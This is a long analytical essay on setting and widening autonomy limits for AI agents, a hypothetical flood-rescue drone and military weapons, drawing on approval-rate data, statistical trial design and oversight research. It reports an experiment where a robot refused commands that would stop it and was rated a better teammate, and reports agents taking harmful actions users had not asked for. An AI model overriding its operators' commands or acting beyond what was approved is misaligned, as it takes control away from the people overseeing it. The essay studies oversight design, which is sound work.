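Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

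An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on projects they cared about. Still, the difference is so large that carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it. The fall during a session is also hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

People who tire of approval requests may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had not approved the agent's actions individually. In 31, the request had given the user too little information, for example by showing a short command that would run a much longer hidden program. A request from the drone such as "Approve action 14?" would have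 the same fault. The coordinator could better judge a request such as "Drop the only raft on the school roof, where two people are visible?"

Asking fewer questions can therefore make a team safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets less reliable with each request, and found that more dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review than when about two-thirds were. This result depends on the assumption about fatigue, so it shows what could happen but doesn't establish the best level for real people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that have a high impact or an uncertain outcome, which is much the same as applying the expected-value rule.

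Another approach is to have people make more decisions beforehand, when they aren't in a hurry. The results so far are mixed. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules that allowed a kind of action, prohibited it, or required the agent to ask. Only 26 of their 140 rules allowed or prohibited something outright. The rest required the agent to ask, and the users then approved most of the unwanted actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the users' rules, users had approved 133. A rule against all access to private data would have blocked every unwanted action of that kind without blocking any necessary ones. People who write "ask me" may be putting off a decision that they will later make with less care.

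Requests for approval seem to work better when they cover a whole plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, but 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. The plans may have been worse, but a plan also gives a person more to disagree with. The drone could ask the coordinator once to approve its route through a district, then ask again only about the raft.

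### Who adjusts the autonomy

The right amount of autonomy changes during a mission, so either the person or the machine has to notice and adjust it. Autonomy is *adaptable* if the person adjusts it and *adaptive* if the machine does. Adaptable autonomy keeps the person in charge but requires their attention just when they are busiest. Adaptive autonomy avoids this, but the machine's adjustments may surprise people.

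In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) compared a robot that only followed commands with one that gave its own goals more priority as time ran out. Ten students each did three four-minute runs with each robot in a simulated space mission. They solved multiplication problems, which stood in for measuring rocks, while directing a robot on a screen to a place from which it could transmit the results. Late in a run, the second robot looked for a transmission point by itself and refused commands that would have stopped it, telling the student why.

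| Average per student | Robot that set its own priorities | Robot that only followed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| "Acted like a member of the team", from 1 to 9 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The robot that set its own priorities transmitted far more often and needed fewer commands. The students' gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten students gave it a command that it refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot. Explaining its refusals may have helped, but the experiment didn't test the effect of the explanations separately.

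The experiment shows that some initiative was better than none in a task with a deadline that people tended to miss. It doesn't show that people accept disobedience in general, because the robot always had a good reason to refuse. The researchers left robots whose initiative does harm for later study. They also didn't test an adaptable robot, since the students couldn't give the obedient one more freedom.

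In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which software chose when a person should check its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents through multi-step tasks. When something went wrong, people typically went through the steps again from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo every later step. Checking only at the end can therefore waste a lot of work. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of error, a 30-step job has about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. But checking every step may take longer than doing the job by hand.

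Zhou and colleagues built a model that places the checks where they minimise the expected total time. They tested it with 48 people, who finished about 14 per cent sooner than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. The comparison again lacks a condition in which people chose the checks themselves. In the earlier study, however, six of the eight said they were unsure when to look even though they could interrupt the agent at any time.

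According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The company takes this as a sign that they were still supervising the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but people who go on to use a tool hundreds of times probably differed from other users at the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

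The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while requests for approval made up 11 per cent. This suggests that the agent could detect its own uncertainty to some extent, though the figures can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

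Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, go further and propose letting a team reassign tasks during a mission. Each member, human or machine, would keep a running score of how capable, predictable and principled the others had been, and a task could go to the second-best performer if the team distrusted the best. They have tried the idea only with four simulated agents in a maze. In a flood, reassigning tasks this way could leave a boat crew unsure whether the drone or another crew was now responsible for a street, a serious drawback when the gain is only a slightly better match between task and performer.

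The evidence doesn't yet show whether people or machines make better adjustments. Until it does, the service can treat the drone's threshold for acting like its other limits, which are easier to tighten than to loosen. The drone could raise the threshold by itself, such as when its camera fogs up, as long as it tells the crews and doesn't ask more questions than the coordinator can handle. Only a person should lower it, during the flight or beforehand as a written step in a strategy.

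## Testing the limits, then widening or narrowing them

Only a person may loosen the drone's limits, and that person needs evidence that the drone can handle the extra freedom. One successful demonstration proves little, since a drone that misses one person in ten will still find everybody on most short flights. The rescue service has to decide how much evidence it needs for each permission and in which conditions to collect it.

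### What the drone has to show

The evidence should be stronger when a mistake could do more harm. A few dozen good flights may be enough to let the drone choose its own routes, because a bad route delays the search by only a few minutes. If it wrongly marks a street as searched and no crew checks, a family may stay on a roof until somebody happens to pass.

The tests should cover how well the drone searches, whether it detects that it has left its operating envelope and carries out the right fallback, and whether the coordinator can take over in the time available. Situations that require a fallback or takeover are rare in ordinary flights, so testers have to cause them, for example by cutting the radio link or fogging the lens. They can test predictability by asking crews to write down what they expect the drone to do next and comparing the answers with what it does.

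### How many trials are enough

Suppose the service wants to know how often the drone misses a person. Each trial needs a person or a stand-in, such as a warm dummy, because a drone that detected nothing would still pass on empty streets.

If the drone misses with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A drone that bad or worse would therefore pass less than one time in twenty. In the usual statistical phrase, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The general limit is

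*p* < 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate they support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below about 10% |
| 300 | below about 1% |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

At 20 minutes each, 30,000 trials would keep one drone flying nonstop for more than a year. Few organisations can do that. A simulator can run that many trials, but its results are only as good as its imitation of trees, rain and people. If a permission would be safe only at a failure rate of one in 10,000, it is usually better to keep a human check, or to have a simpler program enforce the limit from outside.

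A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the 1 per cent claim from about 300 to about 473. A team that makes a small fix after each miss, discards the miss and starts counting again can get 300 clean trials by luck. If the fixes do nothing and the true rate is 1 per cent, it has an even chance of doing so within 14 attempts. The service should decide the number of trials beforehand and keep every result.

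The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers fly 30 times over each of ten streets, and whether the drone succeeds depends entirely on the street. The 300 flights then count as only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure support only a failure rate below about 26 per cent. Repeating a flight over the same street only measures how consistent the drone is.

The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 270 of the 300 dummies were in open streets and 30 were under trees, the service can claim only "below about 10 per cent" for trees, however good the overall figure is. If no test took place at dusk, the service has no test evidence for those conditions.

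### Widening the limits in stages

The service can give the drone narrow limits at first and widen them as evidence comes in. An invented plan for one permission, marking streets as searched, might look like this.

| Stage | What the drone may mark as searched | What moves it up | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. Crews search every street, then compare their findings with the drone's | 300 clean trials in open streets by day | Does not apply |
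| 2 | Open streets by day, with crews rechecking one in five | 300 clean trials under trees by day | Any missed person, or a change to the drone's software |
| 3 | All streets by day, with crews rechecking one in ten | 300 clean trials at dusk | The same |

In the first stage, crews should search before they see the drone's labels, because the labels may influence their judgement. The drone may never leave the second stage, since it misses people under trees. The plan has to allow for that, or everyone will expect the drone to move through the stages on schedule.

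The service should set the conditions for widening or narrowing the drone's limits before the first flight, because afterwards people who like the drone will find reasons why a particular miss didn't count. One missed person is serious enough to justify narrowing the limits, but the same rule would be too strict for minor errors. Suppose the service accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of flights. A drone that meets this standard still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 flights. If the service narrows the limits only after three false alarms in 100 flights, it will wrongly restrict an acceptable drone about 8 per cent of the time and catch one with a 5 per cent rate about 88 per cent of the time.

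The records need to show what the drone did before anyone corrected it. If the drone misses 5 per cent of people and crews catch 80 per cent of those misses, only 1 per cent of people will go unfound during a supervised trial. That share would rise to 5 per cent if the crews stopped checking.

### Retesting a machine that has changed

The results of the 300 trials apply only to the version of the drone that flew them. After any change to the drone's model, instructions or sensors, the service could move it back one stage and rerun the standard trials, adding every case that an earlier version got wrong. The service should also refuse automatic updates during the flood season.

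How urgent it is to test the limits depends on how fast models change, and the best-known measurements of that change come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for two hours.

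In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Limits that an organisation set for a software agent a year ago may therefore be far too tight for the current version, and users who formed their opinion of the agent then are likely to be wrong about it now.

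The gains are uneven, so they don't justify loosening every limit at once. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rescue service that installed a better model might reasonably retest it for wider freedom in planning routes, but leave its limits on judging who needs help most unchanged.

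The service also cannot leave the retesting to others. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined it and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary. Such an evaluation helps the service know that something has changed, but it does not give a failure rate for finding people on roofs.

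### Why a 50 per cent success rate is not enough

Someone who gives a machine a 27-hour task, when that is its 50 per cent horizon, should expect it to fail half the time. This may be acceptable if failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A 50 per cent success rate does not justify leaving a machine unsupervised when failures are harmful or hidden.

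Asking for more reliability shortens the horizon sharply. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, the 80 per cent horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. If the same ratio holds now, 27 hours becomes about five and a half. The curve METR fits has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* the 50 per cent horizon. A fivefold gap between the two horizons gives *k* ≈ 0.86. For 99 per cent success, *t* then has to be about 207 times shorter than *h*, which turns 27 hours into eight minutes.

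The eight-minute figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. The true figure could therefore be well above or below eight minutes. Still, eight minutes would have to be too low by a very large factor for the tasks a model almost never fails to be nearly as long as the day-long tasks it completes half the time.

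A 50 per cent success rate also combines different kinds of task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If users can tell beforehand which tasks it will always complete, they can safely give it more freedom on those. An average doesn't identify those tasks, so users need results for each type of task.

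The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis treated the human times, but that a plausible systematic error in those times would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Forecasts are an even weaker basis for setting limits. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks since then. An organisation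 that loosened its limits in March because it expected much stronger models would have been relying on very noisy data.

### Trust that matches the machine

A crew acts on what it believes the drone can do, which may differ from what the service's tests have shown. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Too much trust leads people to misuse the machine, and too little leads them to ignore help they need.

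Lee and See add two properties of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole machine. Suppose the drone finds 98 per cent of people in open streets and 60 per cent of those under trees. A crew that believes "it finds about 90 per cent" might be right on average, but it will waste time rechecking open streets and leave people behind under trees. Telling crews the separate results is therefore more useful than telling them to be careful.

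People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that prompted them when an event needed a response. All the students had gauges that they knew were always correct. When the computer failed to announce an event, 59 per cent of the students who had it responded, compared with 97 per cent of those without it. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

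The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for a short time, so the percentages won't carry over to a rescue coordinator. The direction of the error is still plausible, and a good record seems to make the error worse. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They noticed 82 per cent of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant.

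When limits are widened in stages, the clean record that earns the drone more freedom also makes the people checking it less alert, just as they are checking a smaller share of its work. The service can measure this effect by putting known errors on the coordinator's screen during exercises, such as an image of a dummy labelled as an empty roof. If the coordinator misses more of them than a year ago, human checking is no longer the safeguard the service assumed when it gave the drone more freedom.

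### How users loosen an agent's limits

Most users of software agents loosen the limits as they go along, without a plan like the one for the drone. For example, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval more often than new users do. The rise with experience is gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust. The company concedes that part of the rise may simply reflect experienced users having learned to change the default setting, which at the time required approval for every action.

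Anthropic also concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company points to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate. Users who closely supervise a model on tasks it fails half the time may be judging it correctly, so the comparison can't show that they are too cautious.

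Other figures suggest that many users are not cautious enough. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, reports from Anthropic's data that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Of those users, 5 per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed the agent to start a programming language such as Python, and some of them may not have realised that this permits almost as much, since a program can do nearly anything.

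In August 2026 Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this as a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the change applied first to individual and team subscriptions, while large businesses and cloud platforms kept the old default for a time so that administrators could review the new one. Vonk, who had already chosen auto mode, observes that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it.

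The company's evidence for this step came from its experiment with dangerous commands and from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model rated the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which mode and for what. The company staged the change by type of customer, whereas the drone's stages follow the type of task. Staging by customer limits how many people a bad change can hurt, but it doesn't show which tasks the change is bad for.

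### How organisations drift towards the edge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known explanation of how limits loosen without anybody deciding to loosen them. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move people away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, which is the hardest to see.

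Suppose the drone has to land with 25 per cent of its battery left. During one flood, a coordinator asks it to search one more street, and it lands with 20 per cent. Nothing goes wrong, and the family in that street is grateful. The next coordinator hears that 20 per cent is fine and tries 15. Each decision is reasonable given the one before it, and the service's figures improve because the drone searches more streets per flight. The first sign of a problem may come when the drone meets a strong headwind, runs out of battery and crashes into the river.

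Several layers of protection don't prevent this, and they can hide it. Rasmussen explains that breaking one safeguard usually has no visible effect while the others hold. For example, crews might stop rechecking streets because the drone is cautious about marking them, while the flight safety manager makes the drone less cautious because crews recheck, so each relies on a protection the other has removed.

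The service can look for signs of erosion before an accident:

- Exceptions become routine, for example when the flight safety manager grants the same one on most flights.
- People approve requests faster and reject fewer of them, although the requests have not become safer.
- Safety margins shrink, such as the battery charge at landing or the distance from helicopters.
- Crews report fewer near misses while the drone flies more hours.
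- The service postpones exercises without the drone, or retests after software updates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93 per cent in March, and by August the company's figure was 97 per cent. The rise does not prove that anything is wrong. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have become safer, or the company may have counted differently. Finding out which requires looking at a sample of the approved actions.

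Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could keep people within a limit for long, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. The better remedy is to make the boundary visible and give people practice in handling it. The coordinator's screen could show the battery charge at landing for the last 50 flights, with a line marking the agreed minimum. If coordinators keep going below the minimum and tests show that a lower one is safe, the service should lower it openly. Otherwise it should enforce the existing minimum in the flight software.

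Nobody can measure the distance to the last boundary in Rasmussen's theory before an accident, so almost any accident can look like the end of a long drift once investigators search the records. Investigators rarely examine organisations that cut the same corners but had no accident. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to monitor than for predicting which organisation will fail.

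### How good the evidence is

*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) reviews 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines. Nearly all the research took place in simulations, often with students who worked together for a few hours. In some experiments, a hidden researcher played the machine. Such studies can isolate a cause because the experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant. But they can't show what happens to trust after a year or whether limits weaken over time, and their participants know that no lives are at risk.

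There is now much more field data. One study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people. Records on this scale show slow changes in behaviour that no laboratory could, such as the increase in unsupervised use as people gain experience. In smaller field studies, researchers have found problems that experimenters hadn't thought to include, such as Team Agent sharing an unfinished poster.

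The field results also support setting limits task by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks without human help. The rate was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

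The 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours looks low beside METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam estimates that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is 33 times longer when extrapolated from benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal data. That factor probably overstates the gap in ability, since people may step in because they have changed their minds, and may give agents some tasks that nobody could finish. But weaker performance in real work is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

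It also fits the results of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 percentage points apart on the real tasks, a difference that someone choosing between them by benchmark would have missed.

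The newer studies change what we know, but mostly about single users working with coding agents, where many errors are reversible. Companies collected much of the data on their own products. Few of the studies have a comparison group, and most record what users allowed or whether the agent finished, not whether anyone was harmed. Very little research yet covers teams whose members hold different ranks and share a machine in an emergency, and no study has shown that widening limits in stages leads to fewer accidents than setting them once.

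The rescue service could produce some of this evidence itself. In its exercises, it could randomly assign some districts to have the drone mark streets alone and others to have a crew check every mark, then count the dummies missed under each arrangement. A single exercise would be too small to settle much, but several services using the same protocol could pool their results.

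## Setting the limits on military systems

Armed forces limit a weapon in much the same order as the rescue service limits its drone. They decide what the weapon is for, test it, say where and when it may act, and name who may stop it. But an enemy will try to defeat those limits, for example by jamming the radio or disguising a target, and a mistake can kill people within seconds. The law of war adds limits that no commander may waive. One is distinction, which permits attacks only on fighters and military objects. Another is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

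### From design to abort

A ship's close-in gun, a guided missile and a loitering munition go through similar steps, but people make different decisions at each step. The gun fires at incoming threats as a last resort. A guided missile such as the Tomahawk flies to one target that people chose before launch. A loitering munition such as the Harpy flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it, destroying both.

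Designers first decide which sensor readings the weapon will treat as a target, and officials review the design and the tests. The force's rules of engagement, its orders on when and against whom its members may use weapons, then determine which uses are acceptable. Planners choose targets that serve the campaign, check them against the law and match each one with a weapon. Schraagen, drawing on Ekelhof's research on military targeting, notes that this work can take months. A commander sets the area, time and type of target, and somebody activates the weapon. People may then be able to watch it and call off the attack.

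| Step | Close-in ship gun | Guided missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers build in a profile of incoming threats | Engineers build guidance towards a target that others will choose | Engineers build in a profile of a class of objects, such as radars |
| Rules of engagement | Allow last-resort defence of the ship | Allow an attack on an approved target | Allow attacks on a class of target in a chosen area |
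| Target selection | The gun picks any object that fits the profile | People pick one target before launch | The munition picks an object that fits the profile |
| Area | The ship's surroundings | One location | A wide area |
| Time | Seconds for each engagement | One flight | As long as the munition can keep searching |
| Target type | Objects within limits of speed and angle that operators set | The chosen target only | Anything in the class |
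| Activation | The crew switches it on | The crew launches it at a known target | The crew launches it without knowing which object it will hit |
| Supervision | The crew watches in real time | Little or none for many types | None for the Harpy |
| Abort | The crew can override or disable it | Possible only for some types | Impossible for the Harpy |

The gun and the Harpy loitering munition both pick their own targets, but comparing them on target selection alone would miss how they differ. The gun's crew is on site, and the gun covers a small area for a short time. The Harpy's crew cannot influence it after launch, and the situation on the ground may change while it searches.

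Limits on area and time can reduce this risk even if the weapon's software stays the same. Suppose objects that the munition would wrongly accept as targets turn up independently at an average rate of *λ* per square kilometre per hour. If it searches an area *A* for a time *T*, the chance that at least one turns up is

1 − e^(−*λAT*)

With a rate of 0.001, a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres has an 18 per cent chance of including such an object, while a half-hour search of 10 square kilometres has a 0.5 per cent chance. The figures are invented, and a city would have a much higher rate. A smaller search is also less likely to find an enemy radar, so the commander gives up some military benefit for the extra safety.

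### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense, as quoted by Schraagen, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If a person selects the target and the weapon only engages it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The gun and the Harpy are therefore autonomous, and the guided missile is semi-autonomous. An operator's ability to override the weapon doesn't change its category, and neither does the use of AI. The ship guns count as autonomous even though engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI.

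The word "select" causes most of the difficulty. In 2015 the analysts Scharre and Horowitz distinguished autonomous weapons, which go after a class of targets across a broad area, from guided missiles, which require the person launching them to know the specific target. Without this distinction, guided weapons that armies have had for 75 years would count as autonomous too. Schraagen calls the distinction superficial, because people also program the class of targets into a loitering munition.

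That is right about who sets the criteria, but it leaves out what people know at launch. Planners who send a missile at a building can find out what stands next to it, while those who send a Harpy can't check its target's surroundings because nobody yet knows which radar it will hit. Proportionality depends on what is near the target, so the American definition draws a relevant distinction.

NATO defines autonomy, but according to Schraagen its terminology database has no entry for autonomous weapons. Under NATO's definition, an autonomous system pursues desired goals within programmed parameters and without outside intervention, using "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". The definition doesn't specify who sets the goals or what it means for a machine to have situational awareness. The ship gun is autonomous if a stored target profile counts as acquired knowledge and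 tracking a missile counts as situational awareness, but not on a stricter reading. Unlike the American wording, NATO's also seems to exclude a system while an operator is overriding it. Officers from two allied countries could therefore disagree about whether the same gun is autonomous, so a coalition's orders should state what each weapon may do rather than rely on the label.

Academic definitions can look more demanding. Taddeo and Blanchard reviewed 12 definitions and wrote their own. Schraagen reads it as requiring a weapon that learns and rewrites its own rules, and concludes that commanders would reject any such weapon. But the text Schraagen quotes requires only that the system can change its internal states to reach a goal, and adds that it "may also" be able to change its own rules. A gun that updates its track of an incoming missile arguably meets the minimum already. The Pentagon's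 terms are also in dispute, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

In the United States, a weapon's category determines who must approve it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the rules and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

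People often misread this as requiring a person to approve every attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, quotes a US colonel who worked on defences against drones and held this view. It says the colonel was wrong. The 2023 version of the policy also lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets.

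An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

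Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only objects
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, with the same restriction to objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

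The guided missile and the ship gun would therefore go through the ordinary approval process, while a new loitering munition like the Harpy would need senior approval. The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers software that only recommends targets, although the software's mistakes could kill as many people as a faulty missile.

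The directive also sets an operating envelope of sorts. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must end the attack once it is outside the limits.

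Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It is also unclear how well the department follows its own rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that, according to officials, weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles, so such lapses could weaken the directive too.

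The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. By early December, no new version appeared to be public. In his contribution to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considered an update sensible because the technology was changing so fast, but warned that its value would depend on its content.

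Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would codify the existing review process and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use for nuclear targeting.

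The draft also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and the system must record how it selected targets. Taken literally, these requirements would rule out the Harpy and any drone designed to keep attacking after it loses contact. Yet the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of such technology, so Congress would need to say whether weapons without a communications link are acceptable. Enforcement could also be a problem because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department had cut by two-thirds.

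### What "meaningful human control" could mean

Many governments and campaigners want a different standard, meaningful human control, but it has no agreed definition. Schraagen breaks the idea down by asking what humans should control, which humans should control it and for what purpose.

People could control each attack, the weapon as it operates, or the whole process that leads up to its use. Under the strictest standard, often called "human in the loop", a person gives informed approval for each action. With a "human on the loop", the weapon acts unless a person intervenes. Schraagen doubts that either gives people much control when operators are tired, stressed and short of time. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado supports this doubt, since a person had approved the shot. Schraagen thinks a Tomahawk missile that nobody steers could comply with the law better than a weapon supervised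 under those conditions, because planners choose its target more carefully.

If control means control of the whole process, no single operator can exercise it, so Ekelhof looks for it in the organisation that chooses targets. Cummings, an engineer, divides control between a strategic layer, where people designate targets in line with the mission and the law, and a design layer, where engineers determine what the weapon can do. Cummings thinks a proven weapon may attack a target without further human control if the target is static, well mapped and within the rules of engagement.

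Moving or newly discovered targets are harder, and for these Cummings proposes certifying the weapon instead of requiring human control. Rigorous and objective tests would have to show that it performs better than people in similar circumstances and is secure against cyberattack.

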